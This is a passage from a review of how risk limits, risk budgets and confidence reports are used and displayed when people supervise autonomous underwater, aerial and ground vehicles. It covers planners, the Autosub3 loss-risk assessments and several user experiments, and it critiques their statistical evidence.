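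These requirements conflict. The robot has to leave the site by 10:15 to be back by 11:00, so the eruption has to begin by 9:45. The chance of that is only about 30%. The software first proposes extending the mission to 4 hours 10 minutes, but the scientist will allow four hours at most. It then proposes keeping to four hours and raising her risk limit to 7.3%, and she refuses. Finally, it proposes shortening the return trip by six minutes, and she agrees.

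The bell curve gives the risk of each plan:

| Plan | Eruption must begin between | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, as requested | 8:45 and 9:45 | 70% |
| 4 hours 10 minutes | 8:45 and 10:55 | 4% |
| 4 hours | 8:45 and 10:45 | 7.3% |
| 4 hours, with a return trip 6 minutes shorter | 8:45 and 10:51 | 5% |

Here, six minutes on the way home are worth as much as 2.3 percentage points of risk. A supervisor who heard only the request for a higher limit could not know this.

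The software finds its proposals in five steps:

1. It replaces each uncertain time with a range, such as 8:45 to 10:51 for the eruption. The probability of falling outside the range is the risk allocated to that event, and these risks may add up to no more than the limit.
2. It checks whether the robot could meet every requirement for any outcome within those ranges, if it decides as it goes and knows only what has happened so far.
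3. If the robot could not, the software identifies a set of requirements that can't all hold. In the example, the culprits are the latest eruption time, the sampling, the return trip and the three-hour limit.
4. It looks for the cheapest way to remove the conflict. It can divide the risk differently, loosen a timing requirement or raise the risk limit.
5. It repeats this until it has a workable plan or runs out of remedies. If the user rejects a plan, it adds her objection to the list of requirements, and every later proposal respects it.

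"Cheapest" in the fourth step depends on weights that the user enters beforehand for each kind of change, in addition to the total limit. The weights determine whether the software asks for more time or more risk first. This brings back part of what Ono and colleagues disliked about penalties, since a large enough benefit can again justify more risk. But the software needs the user's consent to go over her limit, and she can also mark the limit as fixed.

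A negotiable limit protects the vehicle only if people are willing to refuse a higher one. A tired supervisor might accept a 7.3% risk on one dive and a little more on the next. Yu and colleagues wrote the dialogue as an illustration and did not study how real users respond to such offers. They say the software became part of an advisory system for deep-sea expeditions and significantly reduced oceanographers' workload, but they give no measurements.

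Yu and colleagues tested the software's speed on 2,000 simulated dives with random numbers of vehicles, risk limits, survey sites and mission lengths. They gave it 30 seconds for each, about as long as they think users will wait. The software solved 1,640 when the uncertain travel times followed a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely, but only 453 when they followed a normal distribution. The normal distribution makes the risk limit a curved constraint, which is much harder for the optimiser to handle. Even so, the software solved most problems of this kind that had fewer than 100 constraints, which Yu and colleagues consider enough for a ten-hour survey by several robots.

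The faster version treats travel times more than two standard deviations from the average as impossible, which makes its risk figure less reliable. Under a normal distribution, 4.6% of outcomes fall outside that range, which is almost as much as a 5% limit allows in total.

The scientist sees the risk of a proposed plan before the dive. Yu and colleagues do not describe a display that shows the remaining risk once the robot is under way.

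### Thresholds for parts of a mission

Williams's group at MIT also worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on ARCAL, a system for supervising teams of unmanned vehicles. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) illustrates the system with a relief convoy after an earthquake. Aerial and ground scouts survey the damaged roads, the software plans the convoy's route, and operators supervise from one of the vehicles.

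ARCAL divides the area into a grid of squares. For each square, it stores the estimated probability that a vehicle gets across and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It multiplies the probabilities of the squares along a route to get the chance of completing the route. This assumes that trouble in one square doesn't make trouble in the next more likely, which would be wrong for the muddy wheels that Xiao and colleagues describe.

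The software stores the uncertainty in each risk estimate because that uncertainty determines where a scout would be useful. Suppose two roads each carry an estimated risk of 4%, but scouts have surveyed only the first. For a single crossing, an operator has no reason to prefer either. But a survey of the second road might reveal that its risk is 1% or 10%, whereas another survey of the first would change its estimate little. ARCAL's scouts choose their paths to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible in the time they have.

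Operators enter a risk threshold for each part of the mission. The design calls for software that continuously monitors each part and may ask an operator to intervene when that part's risk might exceed its threshold. In one scenario, a team has to pick up a patient and get him to hospital within an hour, at no more than 5% risk, and drop off supplies at a shelter on the way. While the team is collecting the patient, scouts discover that only one bridge is passable and that the roads between it and the shelter carry a 10% risk to him. The operators can accept the extra risk or take him to hospital first and reach the shelter after nightfall by a longer route.

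Like a limit on each path, these thresholds do not cap the risk of the whole mission. Three independent parts with a 5% risk each would give the mission a risk of about 14%. The operator would also learn less than from a running balance, because Bush and Wang describe requests for intervention rather than a display of how much risk the mission has left. When no request appears, she would know only that the software expects no part to cross its threshold, much as with an ordinary warning light that stays off.

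In 2017, the team was still designing and building the parts of ARCAL that deal with the operator. It had finished the planner for the scouts and tested it, without operators, in a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid. The scout headed for the most uncertain areas, as intended.

### A preference instead of a limit

*Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, by Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University, presents an "adverb palette" on which the user mixes three coloured adverbs like paint and sets no limit. *Quickly* favours short paths, *stealthily* favours paths out of enemies' sight, and *safely* favours paths away from obstacles. If the user asks for 50% quickly and 50% stealthily, for example, the map highlights a path to match. A second version has sliders, and a third lets the user draw her own path through points on the map.

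Before she starts, a planner finds a set of paths, none of which is worse than another on every count. The software scores each path on each adverb, from 0 for the worst in the set to 1 for the best, and picks the path whose scores come closest to the proportions in her mixture.

Her percentages are therefore preferences among the available paths and do not measure how dangerous any of them is. A request for 100% "stealthily" selects the least exposed path in the set, even if every path crosses open ground in full view of an enemy. A user would have no way to ask for a path with less than a 5% chance of being seen.

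To calculate exposure, the software estimates the chance that an enemy sees the robot at each point on a path. This chance falls with distance and is zero if an obstacle or a hill blocks the view. The software then adds up the chances along the path, so fifty points with a 10% chance each give a score of 5, which can't be a probability. Because the score has no natural maximum, the interface can't show how much risk remains.

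Shaikh and colleagues claim in their abstract that subjective evaluations suggest people without robotics expertise can plan with the palette. For the evaluation in the paper, they compared the three designs themselves and left a user study for later.

### Acceptable loss on underwater expeditions

Oceanographers who send vehicles under ice have had to put a number on risk for a practical reason. On 16 February 2005, the autonomous underwater vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. The inquiry into the loss recommended a formal process for managing risk. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) describes how the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton began to develop one for the vehicle's successor, Autosub3.

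The vehicle's owner first states an acceptable probability of losing it. Griffiths and Trembanis derive this figure from what the vehicle cost to buy and run, how much use the owner has already had from it, and the owner's appetite for risk. An old vehicle can therefore justify a higher limit than a new one. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009), the expedition's lead scientist then lists the missions she wants and their distances, and the technical team estimates the probability of losing the vehicle on them. The missions go ahead if the estimate is below the owner's limit. Otherwise, the team has to reduce the risk or remove missions from the plan.

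This limit is used only to decide whether a set of missions goes ahead. No planner divides it among the legs of a route and, unlike Yu and colleagues' software, the process does not include an offer to raise it. The limit also covers only the loss of the vehicle. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *Autonomy*, point out that an owner may care most about losing the vehicle, while its users may care more about whether it is available. If a damaged vehicle spends the whole cruise on deck, it uses up none of the owner's acceptable loss, but the scientists get no data.

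In ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire says that regulations help to determine how much risk is tolerable, so owners are not entirely free to set their own limits. He expects research groups to accept more risk to a vehicle when testing new systems, and oil and gas companies to accept very little. He also notes that if a vehicle's obstacle avoidance fails, its operators may have to supervise it more closely to stay within the same tolerance. An observer might mistake this closer supervision for a loss of trust, when the operators are only keeping risk within the limit.

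### From faults to a probability of loss

The team estimates the probability of loss from the record of faults, because very few vehicles have made comparable missions and too few have been lost to count. Griffiths and Trembanis ask experts how likely each fault would be to cause the loss of the vehicle in a particular environment. A jammed rudder that is a nuisance in open water, where the vehicle can surface, may cause its loss under an ice shelf.

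In the earliest assessments, Griffiths made these judgements himself. He was closely associated with the Autosub team, and he and Trembanis accept that this was open to criticism. For *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) instead asked eight experts, none of whom worked for the Centre, to assess 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history.

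Brito and Griffiths report that the experts disagreed widely. For a vehicle under an ice shelf, one expert put the average probability of loss per fault at 7% and another at 39%. In open water, the averages ranged from 0.2% to 7%. The team sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists by how they spread their estimates over the scale, and averaged each group separately. An optimist could still have a higher average than a pessimist. For the ice shelf, one of the two optimists had an average of 20%, while one of the six pessimists had an average of 7%. The optimists as a group also gave a higher probability of loss than the pessimists (98% against 83%) for one of the worst faults, a line that wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it.

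To turn these judgements into a chance of survival, the team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The probability that the vehicle survives to distance r is

S(r) = (1 − p₁/n₁)(1 − p₂/n₂)…

with one factor for every fault in the record that occurred before r. Here p is the experts' probability that the fault would have caused a loss, and n is the number of recorded missions that were still running at that distance. If 30 missions reached 10 km and one of them developed a fault there that the experts rated at 0.3, the chance of survival falls by 1% at that point. In the ordinary method, p would be 1 for a death, so the adaptation lets the team learn from near misses.

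The result can be no better than the judgements behind it. Griffiths and Trembanis cite research in which many experts' estimates drifted towards 0 or 1, and in which technical knowledge did not reduce bias in people's estimates. They looked for real losses to compare with the estimates, but the evidence was confusing. They believed that the manufacturer Hydroid had lost none of about 150 vehicles, while the developers of the Seaglider vehicle lost eight of their first ten.

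Keeping the experts apart prevents them from correcting each other's misunderstandings. In *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) brought them together in a workshop to agree on the risks, and again after an expedition to revise their estimates based on what had happened. On an Arctic campaign, the largest error between predicted and actual risk was 9%. One campaign can't reveal the true probability of losing a vehicle, so the "actual" risk must also depend partly on judgement. Griffiths and Trembanis warn that workshops can lead to groupthink. *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss* describes a third method, which starts with the experts' figures and adjusts them for the conditions the vehicle and its support ship will meet.

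### Autosub3 at Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009, the Southampton team took Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to find out how warm deep water gets under the floating ice and melts it. Beforehand, the Centre's director set a limit for each of four possible sets of missions, depending on how much the scientists could attempt and whether sea ice lay in front of the glacier. Brito and Griffiths give the limits and the first estimates:

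| Set of missions | Director's limit | First estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Even the optimists' figures were more than twice the limit in every case. The director had already fixed the limits, so the team worked to reduce the risk. It redesigned an actuator that had failed on an earlier mission and dropped all of that mission's faults from the calculation. It also introduced a monitoring distance, a stretch the vehicle must complete under observation before the team commits it to the ice.

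Monitoring helps because faults tend to appear early. On the optimists' curve, the chance of survival under an ice shelf drops by about ten percentage points in the first 30 km and by only two in the next 70 km, so a vehicle that has already covered 30 km has about a 98% chance of surviving the next 70. As in the canyon survey, surviving a leg does not restore any of the risk budget. The whole mission is safer because the early faults show up during the monitored stretch in open water, where the crew can usually recover the vehicle.

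The estimates met the director's limits with the distances in the last column. This result depended partly on the team's assumption that Autosub3 would complete ten further 5 km missions without a fault. It also depended on the choice between the optimists' and the pessimists' judgements, which had differed by up to 41 percentage points. Brito and Griffiths do not say which they used for the final comparison.

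There was no sea ice when the ship arrived, so the team began with the minimum set and planned to go on to the full one. The first three missions under the glacier went well. On the fourth, the vehicle hit the ice 55 km in from the edge. It was damaged but returned to open water. It had also found a ridge about 300 m high on the sea floor, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to explore it.

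The team then had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again. Three experts from the Centre judged that a collision like this one would lead to a loss 58% of the time. The team added this figure to the record, fitted a smooth survival curve and estimated a 5% risk of loss for each of two new missions, or 9% for both together. The director authorised both missions, and after a short test dive Autosub3 completed them and returned.

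The 5% deserves a closer look. The published curve is

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

with r in kilometres. It gives a risk of 4.7% for the stretch between 48 km, the monitoring distance, and 100 km. But each mission was to cover about 100 km under the ice. If all of that came after the monitored 48 km, the stretch would run from 48 km to 148 km, and the same curve would give about 8% for each mission and 15% for the pair.

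Brito and Griffiths describe a new estimate of the risk and a new decision that it was acceptable. The team did not keep a running account of risk like the one in Huang and colleagues' planner. The director had accepted a 20% risk for the full set of missions. Judged from the start, a further 9% would fit within that limit only if the earlier missions had used no more than about 12%, but Brito and Griffiths do not report such a calculation.

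Autosub3's return is weak evidence for the estimate. It would return from both missions 91% of the time if the true risk was 9%, and half the time if the true risk was 50%. The campaign is better evidence that a limit can change what people do. Because of the limit, the engineers redesigned a part and the team monitored the vehicle before each commitment to the ice. Brito and Griffiths also argue that the numbers helped justify continuing after the collision, whereas people usually expect a risk assessment to stop things. That is plausible, but there is no record of what the director would have decided without the estimate. He may have had confidence in the vehicle, in the engineers who repaired it or in the calculation, and his authorisation doesn't show which.

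### A model that includes trust

Thieme and Utne, in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, include trust in a calculation of mission risk. They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects and a table at each point gives the probability of every outcome for each combination of causes. The network's final outcome is the joint performance of the operators and an autonomous underwater vehicle. Trust affects it through the operators' own performance, which also depends on their training, experience, workload, fatigue and situation awareness. Trust also affects situation awareness, as does feedback from the vehicle. A display of remaining risk would naturally be part of that feedback.

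In a case study based on the university's underwater robotics laboratory, the model showed two main ways to improve joint performance: using better-trained, more experienced operators, and giving the vehicles more reliable autonomous functions and better situational awareness.

These results come from a model, not from observations of operators. Thieme and Utne drew the arrows from earlier research and built the tables from simple templates, weighting each cause by how strong they judged its effect to be. They had too little data on operators to check the model's predictions properly, so they mostly compared the model with the literature and with other models. The arrow from trust to performance is an assumption, so the model's output can't confirm it.

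The network also can't show two factors influencing each other, because its arrows can't form a loop. In such cases, Thieme and Utne kept the direction that the literature mentions more often. The network therefore includes the effect of trust on what operators notice, but omits the effect of what they notice on their trust. A risk display that helped to calibrate trust would rely on the omitted effect, because the supervisor would see the vehicle's risk and adjust her trust to match.

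## Experiments that show vehicle supervisors a quantified risk

Thieme and Utne's network leaves out how a display affects trust, which only an experiment with people can show. There is no known published experiment in which supervisors see or set a risk budget, although a thesis or defence report may contain one.

The engineers who build the planners have concentrated on whether they work. Ono and colleagues wanted users to command vehicles in a way that was "both intuitive and safe", but they report simulations of the planner rather than trials with users. Huang and colleagues describe "system designers" choosing the numbers in the budget, and did not study how a supervisor would respond to the budget.

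In the three experiments that come closest to testing a risk budget, people saw some measure of risk or uncertainty while they supervised a simulated vehicle or planned its route. None of the experiments set a limit on the probability of failure or displayed how much of a limit remained, so they can't show whether supervisors treat a budget as a ceiling to stay well below or as an allowance to spend. They do offer some evidence on the more basic question of whether showing people a risk changes what they feel and do.

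### A mission-risk score for drone pilots

The most relevant of the three is a NASA simulation of firefighting. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without. In each pair, one drone's battery began to drain too fast during one mission, and a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones during the other. The researchers varied whether pilots worked with or without the assistant first, because half a day's practice could have favoured whichever came second.

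The assistant displayed a mission-risk score from 0 to 100, coloured green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80. A small graph beside it showed the score over the last four minutes. Whenever the score changed, the assistant sent the pilot the new value in a chat message, and the pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. Once the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base, and preselected it in a menu. Pilots without the assistant had the same map, timeline and menu, but had to notice problems and choose responses themselves.

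Dulchinos and colleagues define mission risk as the risk that a mission will finish late or not at all, involve injuries, lose drones or give the pilot an unacceptable workload. They assigned scores to events in advance and scripted the changes, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of failure. The single score combines injuries with delays, whereas Ono and colleagues' air passenger set separate limits for failures that differ this much in severity. The score also works like a live risk estimate rather than a budget, because it can fall again when a danger passes.

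| Measure | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to first action, battery fault | 43 s (5 pilots) | 78 s (2 pilots) |
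| Average time to first action, poor visibility | 34 s (10 pilots) | 67 s (5 pilots) |

The first three rows show no statistically significant difference. For trust, this is weak evidence that the assistant had no effect. With ten people, this kind of comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about as large as its standard deviation across people. The ratings also had little room to rise, since pilots already averaged 4.33 out of 5 without the assistant. The questionnaire asked about trust in the whole ground control station, and Dulchinos and colleagues say it is unclear whether pilots could separate their trust in the assistant from their trust in everything else on the screen.

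Pilots may also have reported high trust without the assistant because most of them did not notice the battery fault when they had to find it themselves. A pilot who misses a fault has no reason to trust the system less or to rate her own awareness as poor, which may be why awareness scores were almost identical in the two conditions.

The pilots' actions differed much more. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant had made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. For poor visibility the split was five to none, which would occur about 6% of the time by chance. Dulchinos and colleagues report in their abstract that objective performance did not differ significantly, which seems too cautious for the battery result.

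The response times are harder to interpret because they leave out pilots who never acted, so the averages without the assistant understate how slowly the group responded. With the assistant, the average for the battery fault covers only five of the ten pilots, although all ten took some action.

The score may have contributed little to these results. The assistant, called HAT for human-autonomy teaming, combined a number, a colour, a graph, chat messages, a recommendation and a preselected menu item, and the pilots got all of them or none. When asked what the assistant added, one pilot said, "Reminder from HAT made sure I didn't miss anything". Others also mentioned the help with monitoring. A plain alarm without a number might have helped them as much. To find out, researchers would have to add a third condition in which pilots receive the same messages and recommendations without the score.

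For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether pilots treated a score of 50 as a limit. Nine of the ten followed the assistant's recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. But the recommendation appeared at the moment the score reached 50 and turned yellow, so the results can't distinguish a pilot who followed the assistant from one who had decided that 50 was too much. The researchers had also chosen that threshold, and no pilot had set a limit of their own. A pilot who had set a 5% limit on the risk of losing a drone, for example, could have compared it with the new figure after learning that the battery fault had raised the risk to 12%.

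The simulation also contained no false alarms and no faults that the score missed, and the assistant's recommended actions always suited the faults. Pilots who accepted the advice were therefore right to rely on it. But the simulation can't show whether the display helped pilots calibrate their trust, because a pilot who believed any number on the screen would have done as well as one who checked it against the battery readings.

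The evidence on how well the pilots and the assistant performed together is also limited. Dulchinos and colleagues recorded whether and when pilots acted, which is only part of what a mission achieves, and did not compare the pilots with automation working alone. Software that carried out its own recommendations would also have acted in every mission, so the results show that the assistant helped the pilots, but not that having pilots improved on automation alone. The questionnaires did not measure how dangerous the pilots thought the missions were or how confident they felt in their own ability.

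Nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful for the mission. With the assistant, the pilots also agreed more strongly that the station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 out of 5, against 4.0 without it). The p-value was 0.045, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time if the assistant had no effect. This was the only significant result among four such ratings, and four independent ratings would produce at least one p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05 about 19% of the time by chance.

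Their complaints may be more useful to a designer. One pilot said the explanation attached to the risk score disappeared before there was time to read it. Several wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask. A supervisor with a risk budget would need at least as much explanation. The remaining percentage could fall because of a planned pass close to a rock or because of a new estimate of the current, and she should respond differently to each.

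Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and say testing hypotheses was not its main aim. They suspect their harder scenario was not hard enough, because pilots rated the workload of both scenarios about the same. They plan larger studies in busier operations, where the assistant might reduce workload more visibly.

### Risk colours in an automated car

The second experiment gave people less help in deciding what to do. In *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver’s Trust*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) put eight drivers aged 20 to 29 in a simulator. The car controlled its own steering and speed, but the driver had to watch the road and could take over at any time. At a junction without traffic lights, the car turned and came into conflict with a motorcycle.

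Hu and colleagues measured the danger by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as they were. In the low-risk version it stayed above two seconds. In the high-risk version it fell below one second, and then the car braked. Each driver went through both versions with three displays:

- an instrument panel with the car's speed and simple icons for nearby traffic
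- the same panel with a risk warning, coloured red up to one second, orange up to two and green up to three
- a head-up display that projected the same colours into the driver's view of the road, on top of the vehicles concerned

These colours are not a risk budget either, because they grade one hazard at one moment, show no probability, and disappear when the hazard does. The drivers could also see the motorcycle themselves, whereas the supervisor of an underwater vehicle usually cannot see the rocks.

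The type of display had no significant effect on perceived risk (p = 0.708) or trust (p = 0.760), which drivers rated from 1 to 7 after each trial, but it did affect how often they took over (p = 0.049). They took over most often with the plain panel, less often with the coloured panel and least often with the head-up display. Hu and colleagues conclude that the head-up display made drivers more confident in letting the car handle critical situations, but the trust ratings don't support that conclusion.

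The experiment does not show that the risk information caused the fall in takeovers. The coloured panel and the head-up display showed the same risk levels in different places, so any difference between them must come from the location or form of the display. Only a comparison of the two panels isolates the effect of the risk information, and Hu and colleagues do not report a separate test of takeovers for that pair. The evidence for an overall effect is also weak, because the p-value of 0.049 is just under the cut-off and they tested the effect of the display on several other measures.

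The eye-tracking results suggest that showing risk on a separate screen draws drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers spent 87% of their viewing time on the road with the plain panel, 72% with the coloured panel and 92% with the head-up display. The difference between the two panels remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Similarly, if someone supervising six vehicles had a risk figure in the corner of her screen, each glance at it would take time from something else.

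Hu and colleagues also report that drivers' pupils were smallest with the head-up display, and they interpret this as a lower mental workload. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the coloured markers projected into the driver's view may have changed the light reaching the eye, which weakens the evidence for a lower workload.

In every trial the car could handle the motorcycle on its own, so fewer takeovers counted as an improvement. If the car had failed to detect the motorcycle, a driver who had grown used to not taking over might have reacted too late. The experiment can't show whether the display helps drivers recognise when the car can handle a situation or makes them more passive in general. Testing this would require trials in which the car makes mistakes and the driver needs to take over.

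Drivers rated the danger at an average of 5.06 out of 7 in the low-risk trials and 5.19 in the high-risk trials, a tiny gap between situations that were supposed to feel very different. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for this gap, but their test can't produce a value that low from eight pairs of scores. They presumably treated several ratings from each driver as though they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

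The drivers' trust did not differ between the two levels of danger (p = 0.622), which isn't surprising, since their ratings barely distinguished the two. A larger difference in danger might have changed their trust. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers in another simulator reported lower trust, took over more often and monitored the car more closely under high risk than under low risk. Their cars were more highly automated, so drivers could do other things until they had to take back control. However, the participants always drove the low-risk route first, so some of the change could come from experience with the car rather than from risk.

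Drivers in Hu and colleagues' experiment took over in 23% of low-risk trials and 52% of high-risk ones. Their average ratings of danger and trust hardly changed, so questionnaires alone would have shown almost no effect of the danger.

Across the whole experiment, drivers who rated an event as more dangerous tended to report less trust in the car (a correlation of −0.665). Perceived danger may lower trust, but the influence may also run the other way, since a driver who distrusts the car is likely to find the same junction more frightening. The drivers also gave the two ratings one after the other, about the same event, which may have strengthened the correlation. Because the displays changed neither rating, the experiment doesn't show whether a display that changed perceived risk would also change trust.

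Ebinger and colleagues also had the automation fail during a third drive. Trust dropped at once and later recovered fully. A single rating at the end of a mission, like the one in the NASA simulation, could miss this drop. Researchers testing risk budgets would need to ask operators about their trust several times, for instance before and after the vehicle uses a large part of the budget.

### Uncertainty on a map of the sea floor

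The third experiment has the closest setting to the canyon survey, but its display is further from a risk budget. In the pilot study *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), 18 participants completed 108 trials in which they drew paths for an underwater vehicle and tried to avoid marine dangers. They worked on a contour map of the uncertainty in depth measurements from field trials of prototype vehicles. The researchers produced the map with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates values between measured points and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

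Risk depends on the vehicle's clearance as well as on uncertainty about depth. A possible error of 10 m in the map's depth hardly matters to a vehicle travelling 200 m above the sea floor, but it could destroy one travelling 15 m above it. A planner with a risk budget calculates how much clearance a given level of uncertainty calls for, whereas the participants had to judge this by eye.

The researchers varied the settings behind the map and recorded how often participants redrew their paths. The Contour setting lowered the redraw rate, with a modest U-shaped relationship. Participants redrew most often at moderate values of another setting, Variance. The study reports that these moderate values reduced ambiguity and improved performance.

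Redrawing is an ambiguous measure, though. An operator may redraw a path because she has spotted a danger on the map or because she can't work out what the map means, so fewer redraws could mean a clear display or a careless operator. To tell which, we need to know whether the final paths were safer and, ideally, whether people allowed more clearance where the map was less certain. The clearance comparison would be especially useful to designers of risk budgets, because it would show how well people can do the planner's job of allocating risk.

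Participants also interacted with an AI agent meant to make them doubt their performance on each trial. It appeared with one of three faces, which differed in realism. In the study, the agent's appearance affected trust behaviour, and people tolerated less risk in more complex environments. Because the agent cast doubt on participants' own performance, a change in the paths they drew after meeting it could reflect either their self-confidence or their trust in a machine.

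In this experiment, people drew the route themselves, whereas a supervisor with a risk budget would normally decide whether to accept a route from the planner. Her trust in the planner would affect that decision, but it plays no part when she draws the route herself. The result about complexity may apply more readily to supervisors. If people accept less risk when an environment looks complicated, a supervisor might set a lower budget for a canyon full of rocks than for an open plain, even if the scientific reward were the same. She would then count the danger twice, since the planner already allows for the rocks when it computes the probability of collision.

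### When the loss is real

All three experiments used simulated vehicles or routes on a screen. A NASA pilot who let a drone's battery run down did not lose a real drone, and Hu and colleagues' drivers each received 50 yuan for completing the experiment. People who could lose an expensive vehicle, or an expedition's only chance to collect data, may attend much more closely to a risk figure. They may also refuse to let the vehicle use a risk budget that they would readily let it use in a simulator.

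Operating records can show how people behave when the vehicle is irreplaceable. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how operators supervised the Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identifies four aspects of operation that changed with perceived risk, including how far the rover travelled and how often operators used its autonomous driving. This was not an experiment, and the operators had no risk budget. The terrain and scientific goals may also have changed over the same period.

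The wheel damage gave the operators both a reason to worry and new information about the actual danger. If they changed how often they let the rover drive itself, they may have been responding sensibly to ground that was wearing out the wheels, even if they trusted the driving software as much as before.

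## Experiments with machines that report their own confidence

The firefighting pilots saw risk scores that researchers had scripted. A vehicle can also estimate its own chance of success by simulating a mission many times before it leaves. Reporting this confidence informs the supervisor, as a risk budget does, but she doesn't set a limit on the risk the planner can take. Researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when they see such reports, and what happens when the reports are wrong.

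### Sending out a delivery truck

In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed summarise an online experiment with 255 paid participants that Brett Israelsen reported in his 2019 doctoral thesis. Each participant supervised an autonomous truck that had to cross a road network before a roaming bandit caught it. For each of 30 different deliveries, the participant decided only whether to dispatch the truck. Some participants saw no assessment from the truck. Others saw its ratings of the likely outcome, of its own planning software (the solver), or of both, on a simple scale.

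A successful delivery earned one point, a capture lost one, and keeping the truck at home lost a quarter of a point. If p is the chance of success, dispatching the truck earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than −0.25 whenever p is above 37.5%. A participant who wanted the best score should therefore have accepted a capture risk of up to 62.5%, far above any limit an owner would set for an expensive vehicle.

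The assessments had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker positive effect on reported trust and a negligible effect on decision time. McGinley and Ahmed give no figures for these effects in their summary.

The score could improve much more than trust. Suppose half the deliveries have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. A participant who can't tell them apart and dispatches the truck every time scores zero on average, while one who dispatches it only on the easier deliveries scores 5.25. The truck drives no better in the second case, and its reports show that it is likely to fail on the harder half, so the participant has good reason to trust the reports but little reason to think more highly of its driving.

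### How the truck rates its chances

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two assessments work. In its version of the problem, the truck carries doughnuts and a motorcycle gang pursues it. The truck's planner receives 1,000 points for reaching the destination and loses 100 for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches the truck. The evaluator, who may be the supervisor, sets a minimum acceptable total. With a minimum of zero, the truck has to arrive within ten steps.

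The truck simulates the delivery many times and adds up the points from each run. U is the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting zero for those that fall short. L is the average shortfall, counting zero for those that don't. The outcome assessment, in its simplest form, is

outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the minimum, to 1, when every run exceeds it. At 0, gains and shortfalls balance.

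This score depends on points as well as the probability of success, so it can be negative even when the truck will probably get through. Suppose the truck gets through in 60% of runs, for a total of 600 points, and the gang catches it in the other 40%, for −1,200. Then U is 360 and L is 480, so the score is about −0.14. Under the experiment's scoring rule, a participant should still dispatch this truck, because 60% is well above 37.5%. The score is negative because the planner's points penalise a capture more heavily than the participant's do.

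Missions with very different chances of loss can also produce the same score. If a survey vehicle gains 10 points by returning and loses 90 if it is destroyed, a 10% chance of loss gives a score of 0. A 50% chance gives the same score if the gain and the loss are both 10 points. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score could mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or the reverse. A supervisor who accepts at most a 5% chance of losing her vehicle couldn't tell from the score whether a mission met that limit.

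A simpler version counts only whether each run meets the minimum. If a share p of the runs meet it, the score is 2p − 1, so a 95% chance of success gives 0.90. The supervisor can convert the score into a probability and compare it with her limit. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this version when the outcome is either success or failure, but it ignores how large a success or failure is.

The second assessment, solver quality, concerns the truck's planning software, or solver, which samples possible futures and may not have time to examine enough of them. Before deployment, engineers run a slower but more trusted solver on example problems and train a statistical model to predict how well that solver would do on a new road network. The truck then compares its own simulated results with the model's prediction.

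Supervisors need this comparison because a bad plan can make a mission look harder than it is. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, the road network had several escape routes, and a fully computed plan did well. When the solver stopped too early, every simulated run fell below the minimum, and the outcome assessment dropped to −1. A supervisor who saw only that score would cancel the delivery. If she also saw that solver quality was low, she might give the truck more computing time.

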